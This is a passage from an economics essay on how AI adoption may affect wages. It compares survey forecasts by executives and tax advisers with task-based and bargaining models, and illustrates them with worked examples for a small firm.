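For 2026, firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to lower labour costs per worker by 0.28 percent, and smaller firms expected a 0.36 percent reduction. Both groups expected output per worker to rise by about 3 percent. For 2025, executives credited AI with raising output per worker by 2.1 percent at large firms and 1.7 percent at small ones, and said it had barely changed labour costs per worker (−0.03 and −0.06 percent, respectively).

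These forecasts are consistent with rising pay. An executive who would otherwise plan a 3.5 percent rise, and who thinks AI will lower labour costs by 0.3 percent, would still plan a rise of about 3.2 percent. Labour costs also include benefits, and the average can fall without anyone losing money if new recruits earn less than the people they replace. However, the executives also expected staffing changes that would tend to raise the average. They forecast that the share of routine clerical staff would fall by 0.76 percentage points in 2026 and that the share of skilled technical staff would rise by 0.62. If a technical employee costs 50 percent more than a clerk, a shift of that size would raise the average by roughly a quarter of a percent.

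The answer options limit what these figures can show. Executives chose from bands such as "little to no change", an increase of 1 to 5 percent, or an increase of more than 10 percent. Baslandze and colleagues counted "little to no change" as zero and used the midpoint for most other bands, so 1 to 5 percent became 3 percent. An average of −0.3 percent would result if nine in ten firms chose no change and the tenth chose a small decrease. Executives who expected AI to raise pay by half a percent had no better option than "little to no change".

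With normal rent sharing, pay responds to output per worker with an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.15, so a 3 percent rise in a firm's output per worker raises pay by 0.15 to 0.45 percent. An executive would probably record that as no change, and the tax advisers' 0.3 points would also be recorded as no change. The survey can rule out plans to raise pay in line with output per worker, because many executives would then have chosen an increase of 1 to 5 percent, and the average would be well above zero.

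Firms have smaller productivity gains to share with workers than the 3 percent figure suggests. When Baslandze and colleagues calculated productivity from the executives' forecasts of revenue and employment, the gain for 2026 was 2.4 percent at large firms and 1.6 percent at small ones. They think revenue will catch up with the improvements executives already see. If so, some owners may be waiting for that revenue before they consider pay. The executives may also be too optimistic about their software.

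Baslandze and colleagues report in *How Might AI Change the Workplace?*, a summary for the Atlanta Fed, that firms bought AI more to raise productivity than to cut labour costs. On a scale from 0 to 4, executives gave production efficiency an average of 2.9 and labour cost reduction 2.0. Large firms rated labour cost reduction at 2.3 and small firms at 1.9. The small expected fall in labour costs per worker therefore looks more like a side effect of buying AI than a goal.

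Executives seem to forecast their firms' wage growth fairly well. In the Internet Appendix to their paper, Baslandze and colleagues compared year-ahead forecasts with what the same companies later reported. They averaged the answers for 14 industries in each year from 2022 to 2025, and the forecasts closely matched the outcomes across the 56 pairs of averages. Brüll and colleagues had no such check for the tax advisers.

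The check is still a weak test of forecasts about AI. Averaging by industry hides the errors of individual firms, which may be large. In one pair of charts by Yotzov and colleagues, firms that forecast sales growth ten percentage points higher than others had sales growth only about five points higher, and employment forecasts were about as accurate. An executive can also forecast total wage growth correctly without knowing how much of it is due to AI. A finance director who sees every budget should know next year's pay rise, but cannot observe what it would have been without AI.

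### How large a gain executives expect

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI would affect headcount and sales per employee, but not how it would affect pay. In the March 2026 revision of *Firm Data on AI*, executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4 percent over three years, which corresponds to 0.8 percent more output and 0.7 percent fewer jobs. American executives expected a 2.25 percent productivity gain and 1.2 percent fewer jobs, while British executives expected a 1.9 percent gain and 1.4 percent fewer jobs.

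These forecasts imply a limit on the money available for pay. If pay rose in line with sales per employee, the average firm's wage bill would grow by about 0.7 percent over the three years, slightly less than its sales. If AI had no effect on pay, the wage bill would shrink by 0.7 percent while sales grew by 0.8 percent. About half of the average productivity gain comes from having fewer employees, and in Britain nearly three-quarters does. Among the British firms that said how they would reduce staff, about two-thirds of the reduction was to come from hiring fewer people, which gives those firms less reason to raise their pay offers.

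A productivity gain of 1.4 percent over three years is a little under 0.5 percent a year. If employers passed all of it on, a yearly pay rise of 3 percent would become about 3.5 percent. If wages rise with productivity at an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.15, the extra would be only 0.02 to 0.07 points. A general question about next year's wages, like the one in SAFE, could not detect so small a difference. So when surveys find no effect of AI on expected wages, employers may be keeping the gain or sharing it in the usual proportion.

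Executives' expectations also varied widely. Sixty percent expected AI to make no difference to productivity over the next three years, a quarter expected a gain of less than 5 percent, and 12 percent expected more than 5 percent. Any effect on pay should show up first in that last group. The British panel also collects wage forecasts, so researchers could check whether the executives who expect the largest gains from AI also plan the largest pay rises. The problem of growing firms would remain, but the comparison would follow the same firms over time.

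### What firms believe about their rivals

Whether employers must share a gain depends partly on whether their competitors gain too, and many firms underestimate how common AI investment is among their competitors. In the December 2025 round of SAFE, firms guessed what share of similar firms in their country had invested in AI by June. Among German service firms with fewer than 50 employees, for example, the true share was 35 percent. According to Ferrando and colleagues, 80 percent of firms guessed too low, and the average shortfall was 18 percentage points. Large firms were further off than small ones.

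A manager who mistakenly thinks that few rivals are investing will expect to get ahead of them, and a flat wage forecast fits that belief.

Baumann and colleagues, who designed this part of the survey, told a randomly chosen half of the firms the true share. Those firms raised their estimates of how many competitors would invest in future by 4.3 points and planned to raise AI's share of their own investment by almost 2 points. The same design could also test wage expectations. If managers expect to pay more to keep staff after learning that their rivals are adopting AI, misjudging competitors would partly explain why wage forecasts are so flat.

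### What employees expect

In December 2025, Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 employees in the United States. The employees expected AI to increase the number of jobs at their firms by 0.5 percent over three years, while American executives expected a cut of 1.2 percent. The employees expected a 0.9 percent gain in sales per worker, and the executives expected 2.25 percent. Yotzov and colleagues did not ask the employees what they expected to happen to their own pay.

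Employees and executives expect AI to increase a firm's total sales by similar amounts. The employees' answers add up to about 1.4 percent and the executives' to about 1 percent. They disagree about how many people will produce those sales. Executives know their hiring plans, while employees may be thinking mainly of their own team or may be hopeful.

These expectations could affect pay in two ways. Employees who expect a gain of 0.9 percent will ask for less than those who expect 2.25 percent. At the firm with ten workers, these gains are worth 900 and 2,250 euros per worker, so staff who asked for half would ask for 450 euros instead of 1,125. But people who think AI will bring more jobs have less reason to fear for their own, and may press harder for a raise. The answers do not show which effect is stronger. A survey that asked employees about both AI and their next pay rise would be more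 useful than either figure.

### The surveys compared

The figures below from SAFE and the tax advisers' survey cover all wage growth, while those from the CFO Survey cover only the part due to AI.

| Survey and analysis | Date | Horizon | Question asked | Wage result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German tax advisers, Brüll and colleagues | November 2024 to April 2025 | 12 months | Planned change in the average hourly wage, after random information about automation | +0.3 points |
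| SAFE, *Bulletin* article by Ferrando and colleagues | December 2025 round | 12 months | Expected change in wages, heavy AI users against non-users | +0.6 points |
| SAFE, longer paper by Ferrando and colleagues | December 2025 round | 12 months | The same, allowing for more firm characteristics | No significant difference |
| CFO Survey and supplements, Baslandze and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | 12 months | Effect of AI on labour costs per worker | −0.28% at large firms, −0.36% at small firms |
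| Executives in four countries, Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | 3 years | Effect of AI on headcount and sales per employee | Pay not asked |
| Employees in the United States, Yotzov and colleagues | December 2025 | 3 years | Effect of AI on the employer's headcount and sales per worker | Pay not asked |

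## Why automation can raise output per worker but not the value of labour

The productivity gains in these surveys are averages per employee. The wage an employer will pay one more worker depends instead on the marginal product of labour, which automation can lower while raising the average.

### Tasks and the labour share

Economists usually analyse this with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale developed. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) applies it to American industries, and *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) reviews its newer versions. The model treats output as the result of many tasks. A tax practice, for example, has to collect receipts, post them, match them to bank statements, prepare the return and answer the client's questions. Each task goes to people or machines, whichever can do it more cheaply. Automation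 means machines or software become able to do a task that only people could do before.

Automating some tasks lowers the cost of the whole service, so the firm can produce more and needs more of the work that people still do. Economists call this the productivity effect, and it pushes wages up. But workers now earn money from a smaller range of tasks, and this displacement effect pushes wages down.

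The simplest version of the model reduces to one equation:

wage = labour share × value added per worker

At any firm this is true by definition. The model adds a reason for the labour share to change. If customers spend a fixed proportion of their money on each task, the labour share equals the share of tasks, by value, that people do. In growth rates:

wage growth ≈ growth in value added per worker + growth in the labour share

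The labour share also determines how much an extra worker adds. With a share of 0.50, hiring 1 percent more people raises output by 0.50 percent. If the share drops to 0.48, it raises output by only 0.48 percent, because the new workers can speed up only the tasks that people still do. The marginal product of labour is therefore 0.48 times average output per worker, and employers who compete for staff will pay that amount.

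Suppose the work of the firm with ten workers consists of 100 tasks of equal value. People do 50 and capital does the other 50. (The simple model has no category for profit, so capital's half covers both the 30,000 euros of capital costs and the 20,000 of profit.) Software then takes over two of the workers' tasks, at this firm and at all its competitors, and the labour share falls from 0.50 to 0.48, a fall of 4 percent. The wage falls about 2 percent if value added per worker rises 2 percent, but rises about 2 percent if value added per worker rises 6 percent.

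Whether the gain is 2 percent or 6 percent depends on how much cheaper the software is. With staff and capital fixed, output rises by roughly the share of tasks moved to software, here 0.02, times the natural logarithm of the ratio of a worker's cost to the software's cost on those tasks. If the software costs an eighth as much as a worker, output rises by 0.02 × 2.08, or about 4 percent, which is just enough to keep the wage unchanged.

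| Software's cost per task, as a share of a worker's | Value added per worker, euros | Labour share | Wage, euros | Change in wage | Left for capital and profit, euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 | | 50,000 |
| 90% | 100,130 | 48% | 48,060 | −3.9% | 52,070 |
| 36% | 102,000 | 48% | 48,960 | −2.1% | 53,040 |
| 12% | 104,170 | 48% | 50,000 | 0% | 54,170 |
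| 5% | 106,000 | 48% | 50,880 | +1.8% | 55,120 |

The 90 percent row is an example of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. The software is just good enough for firms to adopt but saves them very little, so almost no productivity effect offsets the displacement. An automated phone line that costs slightly less than a receptionist and serves callers no better would fit this description. Each owner who installs one saves a little money, while workers as a group lose nearly 4 percent of their pay. Workers would be better off if very capable software took over the same tasks, because the productivity effect would be larger.

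Whether a firm belongs in the bottom row depends on the cost of a finished task. AI subscriptions cost a tiny fraction of a clerk's salary, but if a clerk has to check every entry the software drafts, most of the cost of the task may still be the clerk's time, and the saving will be modest.

The table is pessimistic in one respect, because it holds capital fixed. If automation makes capital more profitable and investors supply more of it, each worker has more equipment and software, and value added per worker rises further. Autor and Thompson (2025) point out in *Expertise* that average wages generally rise with new technology when the capital stock can grow, but not necessarily when it is fixed. Investment takes years, so the fixed-capital case may be closer to what a manager faces over the period a wage survey covers.

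A single firm could not cut pay to 48,960 euros while its competitors paid 50,000, so it would keep paying 50,000 and employ fewer people. If total value added came to 1.02 million euros and 48 percent of it went to wages, the firm would need the equivalent of 9.8 workers instead of ten. Displacement at one firm therefore reduces headcount, and it puts downward pressure on wages only when many firms do the same and the people they no longer hire look for work elsewhere. The forecasts that Yotzov and colleagues collected are consistent with the first stage, the reduction in headcount, since about half of the productivity gain that executives expect comes from having fewer employees.

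The same executives expected a gain of only 1.4 percent over three years. Pay would stay flat despite that gain if the labour share fell from 50 to 49.3 percent, which would require software to take over less than 1 percent of the firm's tasks.

### AI that helps and new tasks

AI can also help people with tasks that they continue to do. Suppose the ten workers keep all 50 of their tasks and do them 4 percent faster. Because these tasks make up half of the value, output rises about 2 percent. The labour share stays at 50 percent, and the wage rises to 51,000 euros. With automation and the same 2 percent gain, the wage was 48,960. A manager at either firm would report a 2 percent productivity gain to a survey, and yet what their workers are worth differs by about 2,000 euros a year. (If customers want only so much of what these workers do, faster work can lower the labour share too.)

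New tasks also raise the value of labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that the labour share always rises when a technology creates work for which people are better suited than machines, which they call the reinstatement effect. For example, a tax practice might begin to sell monthly cash-flow advice because its software now produces up-to-date accounts. If such work brought the labour share back from 48 to 50 percent, the 2 percent gain would again mean a wage of 51,000 euros. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer from industry data that slower employment growth in the United States over the three decades before 2019 reflected weaker reinstatement, slower productivity growth and faster displacement, particularly in manufacturing. New work usually takes decades to become a large part of employment. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18 percent of American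 workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Occupations combine difficult tasks with easy ones, which the discussion so far has treated alike, and the effect of automation on pay depends on which of them software takes over. Autor and Thompson build their model on this difference. They define expertise as the ability to perform particular tasks, and assume that a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can, but not the reverse. They also assume that an occupation's tasks are bundled, so everyone in the job must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

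If software takes over a job's easy tasks, workers spend more of their time on the hard ones. They produce more and few others can replace them, so their pay rises. If it takes over the hard tasks, people who could not do the job before can now apply. Employment rises, and competition from the newcomers lowers pay for those already in the job, even though each worker produces more.

In 1980, bookkeeping clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers later took over. This left bookkeeping clerks with tasks that require training, such as resolving discrepancies, and left inventory clerks mostly with counting, weighing and stocking goods. Autor and Thompson estimate that between 1980 and 2018 the number of American bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to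 $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 and matched them to wages and employment in 303 occupations. They measured how expert each task is by the vocabulary of its description. Rare words that mostly turn up in one field, such as "luminance", suggest an expert task, while words such as "color" do not. In occupations that lost inexpert tasks, pay rose and employment fell. In those that lost expert tasks, pay fell and employment rose.

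An occupation's tasks can change for reasons unrelated to automation, so Autor and Thompson also used only the change they could predict from each occupation's routine tasks in 1977, and they found the same pattern. The number of tasks mattered separately, with occupations that gained tasks growing and those that lost tasks shrinking.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment of bookkeeping clerks may instead have fallen because clients wanted only so much bookkeeping, which a few productive clerks could supply. Their model excludes this by assuming that demand for an occupation's output rises strongly as it gets cheaper. Average pay can also rise because lower-paid workers leave. If an office has three clerks earning 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 euros and the lowest-paid one leaves, the average rises from 50,000 to 55,000 without anyone getting a raise. A rise in average pay in a shrinking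 occupation is therefore weak evidence that employers will pay their present staff more.

Even if the whole rise were genuine, 39 percent over 38 years is only about 0.9 percent a year after inflation, which would hardly show in a 12-month pay forecast.

For today's bookkeepers, the effect depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it posts the invoices and matches the payments, the remaining clerks will deal with odd transactions and disputes with the tax office. A practice will need fewer of them and have to pay them more. If AI also works out how to treat the odd transactions, leaving clerks mainly to scan documents and phone clients for missing receipts, most people with office experience could do the job, which would put downward pressure on trained clerks' pay. Older software mostly did routine work such as posting and matching, because programmers had to write down its rules. Generative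 AI can also work out how to treat some odd transactions. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, apply the argument to AI and conclude that the same technology can raise barriers to elite occupations and widen access to expertise.

The German automation scores do not distinguish these cases, because they give expert and inexpert tasks the same weight. An owner who took the 100 percent score for tax clerks literally would expect no expert work to remain. If the owner instead expected clerks to keep the difficult cases, he or she would expect each clerk to become more valuable, and could reasonably plan a larger raise for a smaller staff.

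### How easily AI replaces people

In a task model, the size of the displacement effect depends on how readily firms can substitute AI for labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to AI, firms reduce their use of labour relative to AI by 2 percent.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, works this out with explicit numbers. In Yango's model, ordinary capital receives about a third of the income from production. The rest goes to a bundle of labour and AI, in which AI's share is 20.6 percent, so labour receives 53 percent of the total. The effect on the wage of a small increase in AI capital, with working hours and other capital held fixed, is

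wage growth = (0.67 − ρ) × 0.206 × growth in AI capital

where ρ equals 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity of substitution. The first part, 0.67 × 0.206, is the productivity effect, and the second, ρ × 0.206, is the displacement effect. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5. If AI capital grows 10 percent, the productivity effect is 1.38 percent, the displacement effect is 1.03 percent, and the wage rises by the difference of 0.35 percent.

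The next table shows the formula's results for other elasticities when AI capital grows 10 percent, with AI's share of the bundle kept at 20.6 percent.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.38% | +1.38% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +1.38% | +0.69% | −0.69% |
| 2 (Yango's main case) | +1.38% | +0.35% | −1.03% |
| 3.03 | +1.38% | 0% | −1.38% |
| 5 | +1.38% | −0.27% | −1.65% |

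Output per worker rises by the same amount in every row, so a manager could not tell from a survey of expected productivity gains which row applies. Between 1 and 3.03, wages rise even though the labour share falls.

In Yango's main case, the wage grows about a quarter as fast as output per worker. At the firm with ten workers, a 2 percent gain would raise pay by about 0.5 percent, or 250 euros. The tax advisers' answers implied a ratio of 0.19, if their forecasts for pay and revenue cover the same period. Yango's ratio arises in a market where employers compete for workers and pay them what their labour is worth. Owners could therefore forecast nearly flat pay without planning to keep the gain from their staff.

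Yango considers an elasticity above 3.03 implausible because estimates in the literature run from about 0.4 to 1.3. But these estimates concern labour and capital in general, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. AI that drafts bookkeeping entries is a much closer substitute for a clerk than a delivery van or an office building is. Also, the threshold is 3.03 only if the elasticity between ordinary capital and the labour-AI bundle is exactly 1. If that elasticity is 0.5, in the middle of one range Yango cites, the threshold drops to about 1.5, and the main case of 2 would lower wages.

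*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* models the extreme case in which AI can fully replace one group of workers. That group's wage then equals the price of AI that does the same work, and falls as AI gets cheaper. The paper's charts use three groups of equal size, and in one version only the workers who are essential to making AI produce it. With those values, if AI becomes twice as productive as it was when firms first adopted it, output rises 4 percent. The pay of the replaced workers falls 31 percent, that of the AI makers rises 39 percent, and that of everyone else rises 4 percent. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates. Labour is the only input in this model, so the labour share stays at 100 percent and the average wage rises in line with output, even as the replaced workers' pay falls.

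Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, find a different distribution of gains with a richer model, in which workers can change occupations and learn on the job. They use the careers of a panel of Americans to estimate how skills affect pay. Besides automation and assistance, the model includes simplification, where AI reduces the skill that a task requires, so less skilled workers gain more from it.

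In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise 28 percent and the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th falls 24 percent. Financial clerks are among the occupations that shrink. The occupations that grow the most are often those whose relative wages fall the most, as Autor and Thompson would expect when a job becomes easier to enter.

The average gain drops from 28 percent to 0.3 percent when Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers. Inequality still falls. Both figures compare the economy before and after it has adjusted to AI, so neither is a forecast for next year's pay round.

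### Marginal products and managers' forecasts

These models assume that pay follows the marginal product of labour. Althoff and Reichardt explicitly assume a perfectly competitive labour market, in which a worker's wage equals what the worker adds after the cost of capital. Real employers often pay less. Suppose each worker at the firm with ten workers adds 60,000 euros and earns 50,000. If automation lowers the 60,000 to 58,800, the owner still gains from every worker and has no need to cut pay. If assistance raises it to 61,200, the owner has no need to raise pay either, unless a competitor makes an offer. The task model is therefore a better guide to the pressure on wages over several years than to the next pay rise. It also leaves out pay talks, where an employer may be able to hold wages down merely because it could automate.

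Managers often cannot tell in advance whether AI will replace their workers or help them, because the same software can do either. A tax practice with a waiting list can use it to take on more clients with the same clerks, while one with a fixed list of clients will need fewer clerk hours. Many of the tax advisers may have thought of AI as help, since the scores led more of them to plan training but did not clearly change planned dismissals. Althoff and Reichardt faced the same uncertainty. They had several large language models rate how far AI could automate, assist with or simplify each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress.

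At the firm with ten workers, a 2 percent gain leads to a wage of 48,960 euros if it comes from automation and 51,000 if it comes from assistance. An owner who thought the two equally likely would expect an average wage of 49,980 euros, almost exactly what the workers earn now.

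## How bargaining divides a firm's gain

In the task model, an employer who pays less than the market wage loses the worker at once, so there is nothing to negotiate. In most real jobs, a separation hurts both sides, because the worker has to look for another job and the employer has to find and train a replacement. Both would therefore accept a range of wages, and the wage they agree on determines how much of a productivity gain the worker receives.

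### The bargaining formula

Let y be the value added per worker, k the capital cost, w the wage and b the worker's outside option. Let d be what the firm would still earn from the job if the worker left, for instance because colleagues or software could cover part of the work.

With the worker, the firm earns y − k − w, so keeping the worker is worth y − k − w − d to the firm. The job is worth w − b to the worker. Together these make up the rent:

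rent = (y − k − w − d) + (w − b) = y − k − b − d

The wage cancels out, because it divides the rent without changing its size. In the standard solution, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, the two sides agree on the wage that maximises

(w − b)^s × (y − k − w − d)^(1 − s)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the worker's bargaining strength. At the maximum, s(y − k − w − d) = (1 − s)(w − b), and rearranging gives

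w = b + s(y − k − b − d)

The worker receives the outside option plus a share s of the rent.

Suppose that at the firm with ten workers each worker could earn 48,000 euros elsewhere, and that the work stays undone if someone leaves, so d is 0. The rent is then 100,000 − 30,000 − 48,000 = 22,000 euros per worker. If s is 1/11, the worker gets 2,000 euros of the rent, which gives the wage of 50,000. The table shows how the wage changes when one or more of these quantities change.

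| Per worker, in euros | y | b | d | Rent | Wage | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100,000 | 48,000 | 0 | 22,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Output up 2 percent | 102,000 | 48,000 | 0 | 24,000 | 50,182 | 21,818 |
| Output up 2 percent, and software could cover part of the job | 102,000 | 48,000 | 3,000 | 21,000 | 49,909 | 22,091 |
| Output unchanged, but software could cover part of the job | 100,000 | 48,000 | 3,000 | 19,000 | 49,727 | 20,273 |
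| Output up 2 percent, and other employers pay 1,000 more | 102,000 | 49,000 | 0 | 23,000 | 51,091 | 20,909 |

A 2 percent gain in output raises the wage by 182 euros, or 0.36 percent. Workers get 9 cents of each extra euro of output, and the elasticity of the wage with respect to output is 0.18. If the software that raises output would also let the firm earn 3,000 euros from the job while it is unfilled, the wage instead falls by 91 euros, even though output rises.

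As long as b and k stay the same, the change in the wage is s times the difference between the change in y and the change in d. AI therefore raises pay only if it increases the firm's income with the worker (y) by more than its income without the worker (d). Surveys of executives cover the productivity gain, which is the change in y, but not how well the firm could manage without its staff.

An extra euro that a worker could earn elsewhere adds 91 cents to the wage, about ten times as much as an extra euro of value added at the firm. It therefore matters a lot whether other employers gain too.

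The value of 1/11 for s is an assumption, and many other values are compatible with a wage of 50,000 euros. If the workers could earn only 44,000 elsewhere and s were 3/13, they would also be paid 50,000 today, but a 2 percent gain would add 462 euros to their pay instead of 182. To estimate s, economists have to observe how pay changes when a firm's income changes.

### Measured rent sharing

The review by Card and colleagues reports a typical elasticity of wages to firm productivity of 0.05 to 0.15. It also reports that differences in what firms pay similar workers typically explain 20 percent of all variation in wages. The employer clearly matters for pay, even though pay responds little to changes in the employer's productivity.

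The low elasticities may partly reflect how economists measure productivity changes. Value added per worker goes up and down for many reasons, such as a large order that comes in one year but not the next, and few employers change pay each time. A lasting gain could have a larger effect on pay.

Kline, Petkova and colleagues, in *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), used the decisions of the American patent office to look for such a gain. They linked patent applications from about 2001–2011 to the tax records of firms and their workers. They then compared firms whose first application was initially allowed with firms whose first application was initially rejected, within the same field of technology and the same year. Before the decision, the two groups had similar levels and trends in productivity and pay. Most patents are worth little, so they also predicted the value of each application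 from facts known when the firm applied. Applications with a low predicted value had no detectable effect on productivity or pay, which supports the method.

For the most valuable fifth of patent applications, an initial allowance raised the firm's surplus (pay plus profit before interest, tax and depreciation) by about 12,400 dollars per worker a year. Pay rose by about 3,700 dollars of that. Workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of surplus, and the elasticity of pay with respect to surplus was about 0.35.

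The gains were very uneven. Workers who were at the firm when it applied and who stayed earned about $7,800 more a year, a rise of 11 percent. They received 61 cents of each extra dollar, or 48 cents when Kline and colleagues left out the inventors. Men gained more than women, and most of the money went to people high on the firm's pay scale, including its officers. Starting pay did not change.

Kline and colleagues attribute this pattern to the cost of replacing workers. They estimate that losing an established worker costs such a firm about as much as a new recruit earns in a year, and that established workers receive about 73 percent of that cost as a pay premium. The firm pays this premium to keep them, and retention improved most in the groups with the largest pay rises.

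The estimate of 0.35 is two to seven times as large as those in the review, but the results are closer than they look. Kline and colleagues obtained smaller elasticities, close to those that Card and colleagues report, when they related pay to surplus without using the patent decisions. Their estimates based on the patent decisions are also imprecise, and the 90 percent confidence interval for workers who stayed includes many of the earlier figures.

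Firms may share gains from AI with their staff less than they share gains from patents. A patent keeps rivals out, and the staff who know the invention become harder to replace, whereas any rival can buy AI software, which can make established staff easier to replace. Brüll and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors in which generative AI raised the productivity of customer service agents by 14 percent, with the largest gains among the less experienced. If software helps a new clerk catch up with an experienced one, losing the experienced clerk costs the firm less. In the model that Kline and colleagues use, the pay premium then falls in proportion.

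### When fees rose and pay did not

The case of German architects and construction engineers is closer to tax advice, since the state set their fees. In *Does Regulation Trade-Off Quality against Inequality?*, Rostam-Afschar and Strohmaier (2018) studied an August 2009 reform that raised these fees by about 10 percent on average. Firms had little time to prepare, because the government had presented the final draft only in April. Using Germany's official household survey for 2006 to 2012, they compared architects and construction engineers with other engineers, whose prices the market sets. Relative to that group, owners' net income rose 8 percent, while employees saw no gain.

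Under the bargaining formula, employees should have gained something. Every architecture practice received higher fees at once, so employees' outside options should have improved too, through offers from other practices or the chance to open their own. Perhaps they gained nothing because qualified applicants were plentiful, or because employees did not ask for more.

The survey may also have missed a small gain in pay because it records monthly net income in brackets, such as 1,700 to 2,000 euros. If value added per worker rose 10 percent, the elasticities in the review by Card and colleagues imply that pay would rise 0.5 to 1.5 percent, which would move few people into a higher bracket. The result is therefore good evidence against the idea that firms shared gains generously, but weaker evidence that employees received nothing.

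The owners do not seem to have spent the money on better work either. Rostam-Afschar and Strohmaier found that architects' scores in a ranking by their peers fell by 18 percent after the reform.

### Are the tax advisers unusually ungenerous?

The next table applies the elasticities to a 2 percent gain at the firm with ten workers, where passing on the gain in full would raise pay by 1,000 euros per worker.

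| Evidence | Elasticity of pay | Extra pay per worker, in euros a year |
|---|---|---|
| Review of earlier studies, Card and colleagues | 0.05 to 0.15 | 50 to 150 |
| Bargaining formula with s = 1/11 | 0.18 | 182 |
| German tax advisers' forecasts, Brüll and colleagues | 0.19 | 190 |
| Valuable patents, all workers, Kline and colleagues | 0.35 | 350 |
| Valuable patents, workers who stayed, Kline and colleagues | 0.56 | 560 |
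| Higher fees for German architects, Rostam-Afschar and Strohmaier | No change found | 0 |

The advisers' figure of 0.19 is ordinary. It is about half the patent estimate for all workers, and the upper end of their range, 0.31, is just below that estimate. This is the fairer of the two patent estimates to use for comparison because the advisers were asked about the average wage of all employees. Their 0.19 is higher than the result for architects, the profession most like theirs.

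The advisers' ratio of pay growth to profit growth, 0.12, is more generous to workers than the ratio in either of the following cases, although it looks less so. In the second row of the earlier table, pay rises 0.36 percent and profit 9.1 percent, a ratio of 0.04. With the patent elasticity of 0.35, pay would rise 0.7 percent and profit 8.25 percent, a ratio of about 0.08.

This comparison depends on the size of the firm's profit. If profit per worker were as large as the wage, the same split between owner and staff would give a ratio of 0.1, because the owner's gain would be a smaller percentage of a larger profit. The advisers' figure would then be about average.

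If the advisers do plan to keep most of the gain, they would be doing what most employers in these studies did, whatever the source of the gain.

### The threat of automation

In the fourth row of the table with the formula, the firm buys software that could do part of each job but never uses it. Output does not change, but the wage falls by 273 euros because the firm would now lose less if the worker left. An owner who bargained in this way would pay up to 273 euros a year per worker to have the software in reserve.

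Leduc and Liu (2024) build this threat into a model of the labour market in which employers and job seekers have to search for each other. An employer who fails to fill a post can automate it instead. Automation is most profitable in a boom, when workers would otherwise be in a strong position to ask for higher pay, so the threat holds wages back then. This makes unemployment and vacancies fluctuate more in the model.

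The FRBSF Economic Letter *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), an earlier summary of this work, attributes to automation roughly half of the fall in the United States labour share, from about 63 percent in 2000 to 56 percent in 2018. In the estimated model, the share would have fallen only to about 59.5 percent if automation had stayed at its long-run average. Employment in the model was higher with automation than without it, because employers open more posts when they know a machine can fill them.

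Leduc and Liu estimated the model from data on unemployment, vacancies, real wages and productivity. None of these series measures automation, so they had to infer it from how the four move together. The same letter lists other reasons why workers may have lost bargaining power, including weaker unions, outsourcing and clauses that stop employees from joining competitors. The figure for automation could include some of the effect of these other causes.

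*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) combines American survey data with an index of how easily each occupation could be automated. Workers earned less in occupations that could be automated, whether or not firms had adopted the automation, and their pay rose less with experience in the occupation. The effect was larger where unions were stronger.

Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, found the opposite pattern for unions in German manufacturing. Where local industries were more exposed to robots, employers gained power over workers who do routine tasks, but only in parts of East Germany with weaker unions. Byambasuren also estimated that the average manufacturer pays 79 cents for each euro that one more worker would bring in, and the median manufacturer 89 cents. These figures compare current wages with what one more worker would bring in, so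 they do not mean that workers would receive 79 cents of each euro of a new gain.

The bargaining formula could reconcile the two results. A union that wins a larger share of the rent loses more when the rent shrinks. With s at 3/13 instead of 1/11, a rise of 3,000 euros in d cuts pay by 692 euros instead of 273, which would explain Arnoud's result. But a union may also be able to stop an employer from replacing its members, and then d does not rise, which would explain Byambasuren's. The results may also differ because Arnoud measured the wage and Byambasuren measured its distance from the marginal product.

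The threat of automation is hard to separate from automation itself. Byambasuren notes that workers at firms that already use robots may still fear further automation. The German evidence covers factory robots up to 2018, so it is unclear whether AI now has the same effect on office pay.

### When the job itself goes

In the bargaining formula, a worker whom software could almost replace takes a pay cut and keeps the job. Many wages cannot fall like that because of pay scales, licensing rules or customs about fair pay, so the firm replaces the worker instead.

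Suppose that, after the 2 percent gain, software could do all of one worker's job at the ten-worker firm for 49,000 euros a year. With the software, the firm would earn 102,000 − 30,000 − 49,000 = 23,000 euros. With the worker at a fixed wage of 50,000, it would earn only 22,000, so it buys the software. If the wage could change, the firm and the worker would agree on about 48,090 euros, and both would be better off than if they parted.

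The replacement is also wasteful. The worker's best alternative is a job worth 48,000 euros, while the software costs 49,000. The owner gains 1,000 euros and the worker loses 2,000, so the economy is 1,000 euros poorer. The owner replaces the worker because the wage includes 2,000 euros of rent, which is a cost to the owner but not to society.

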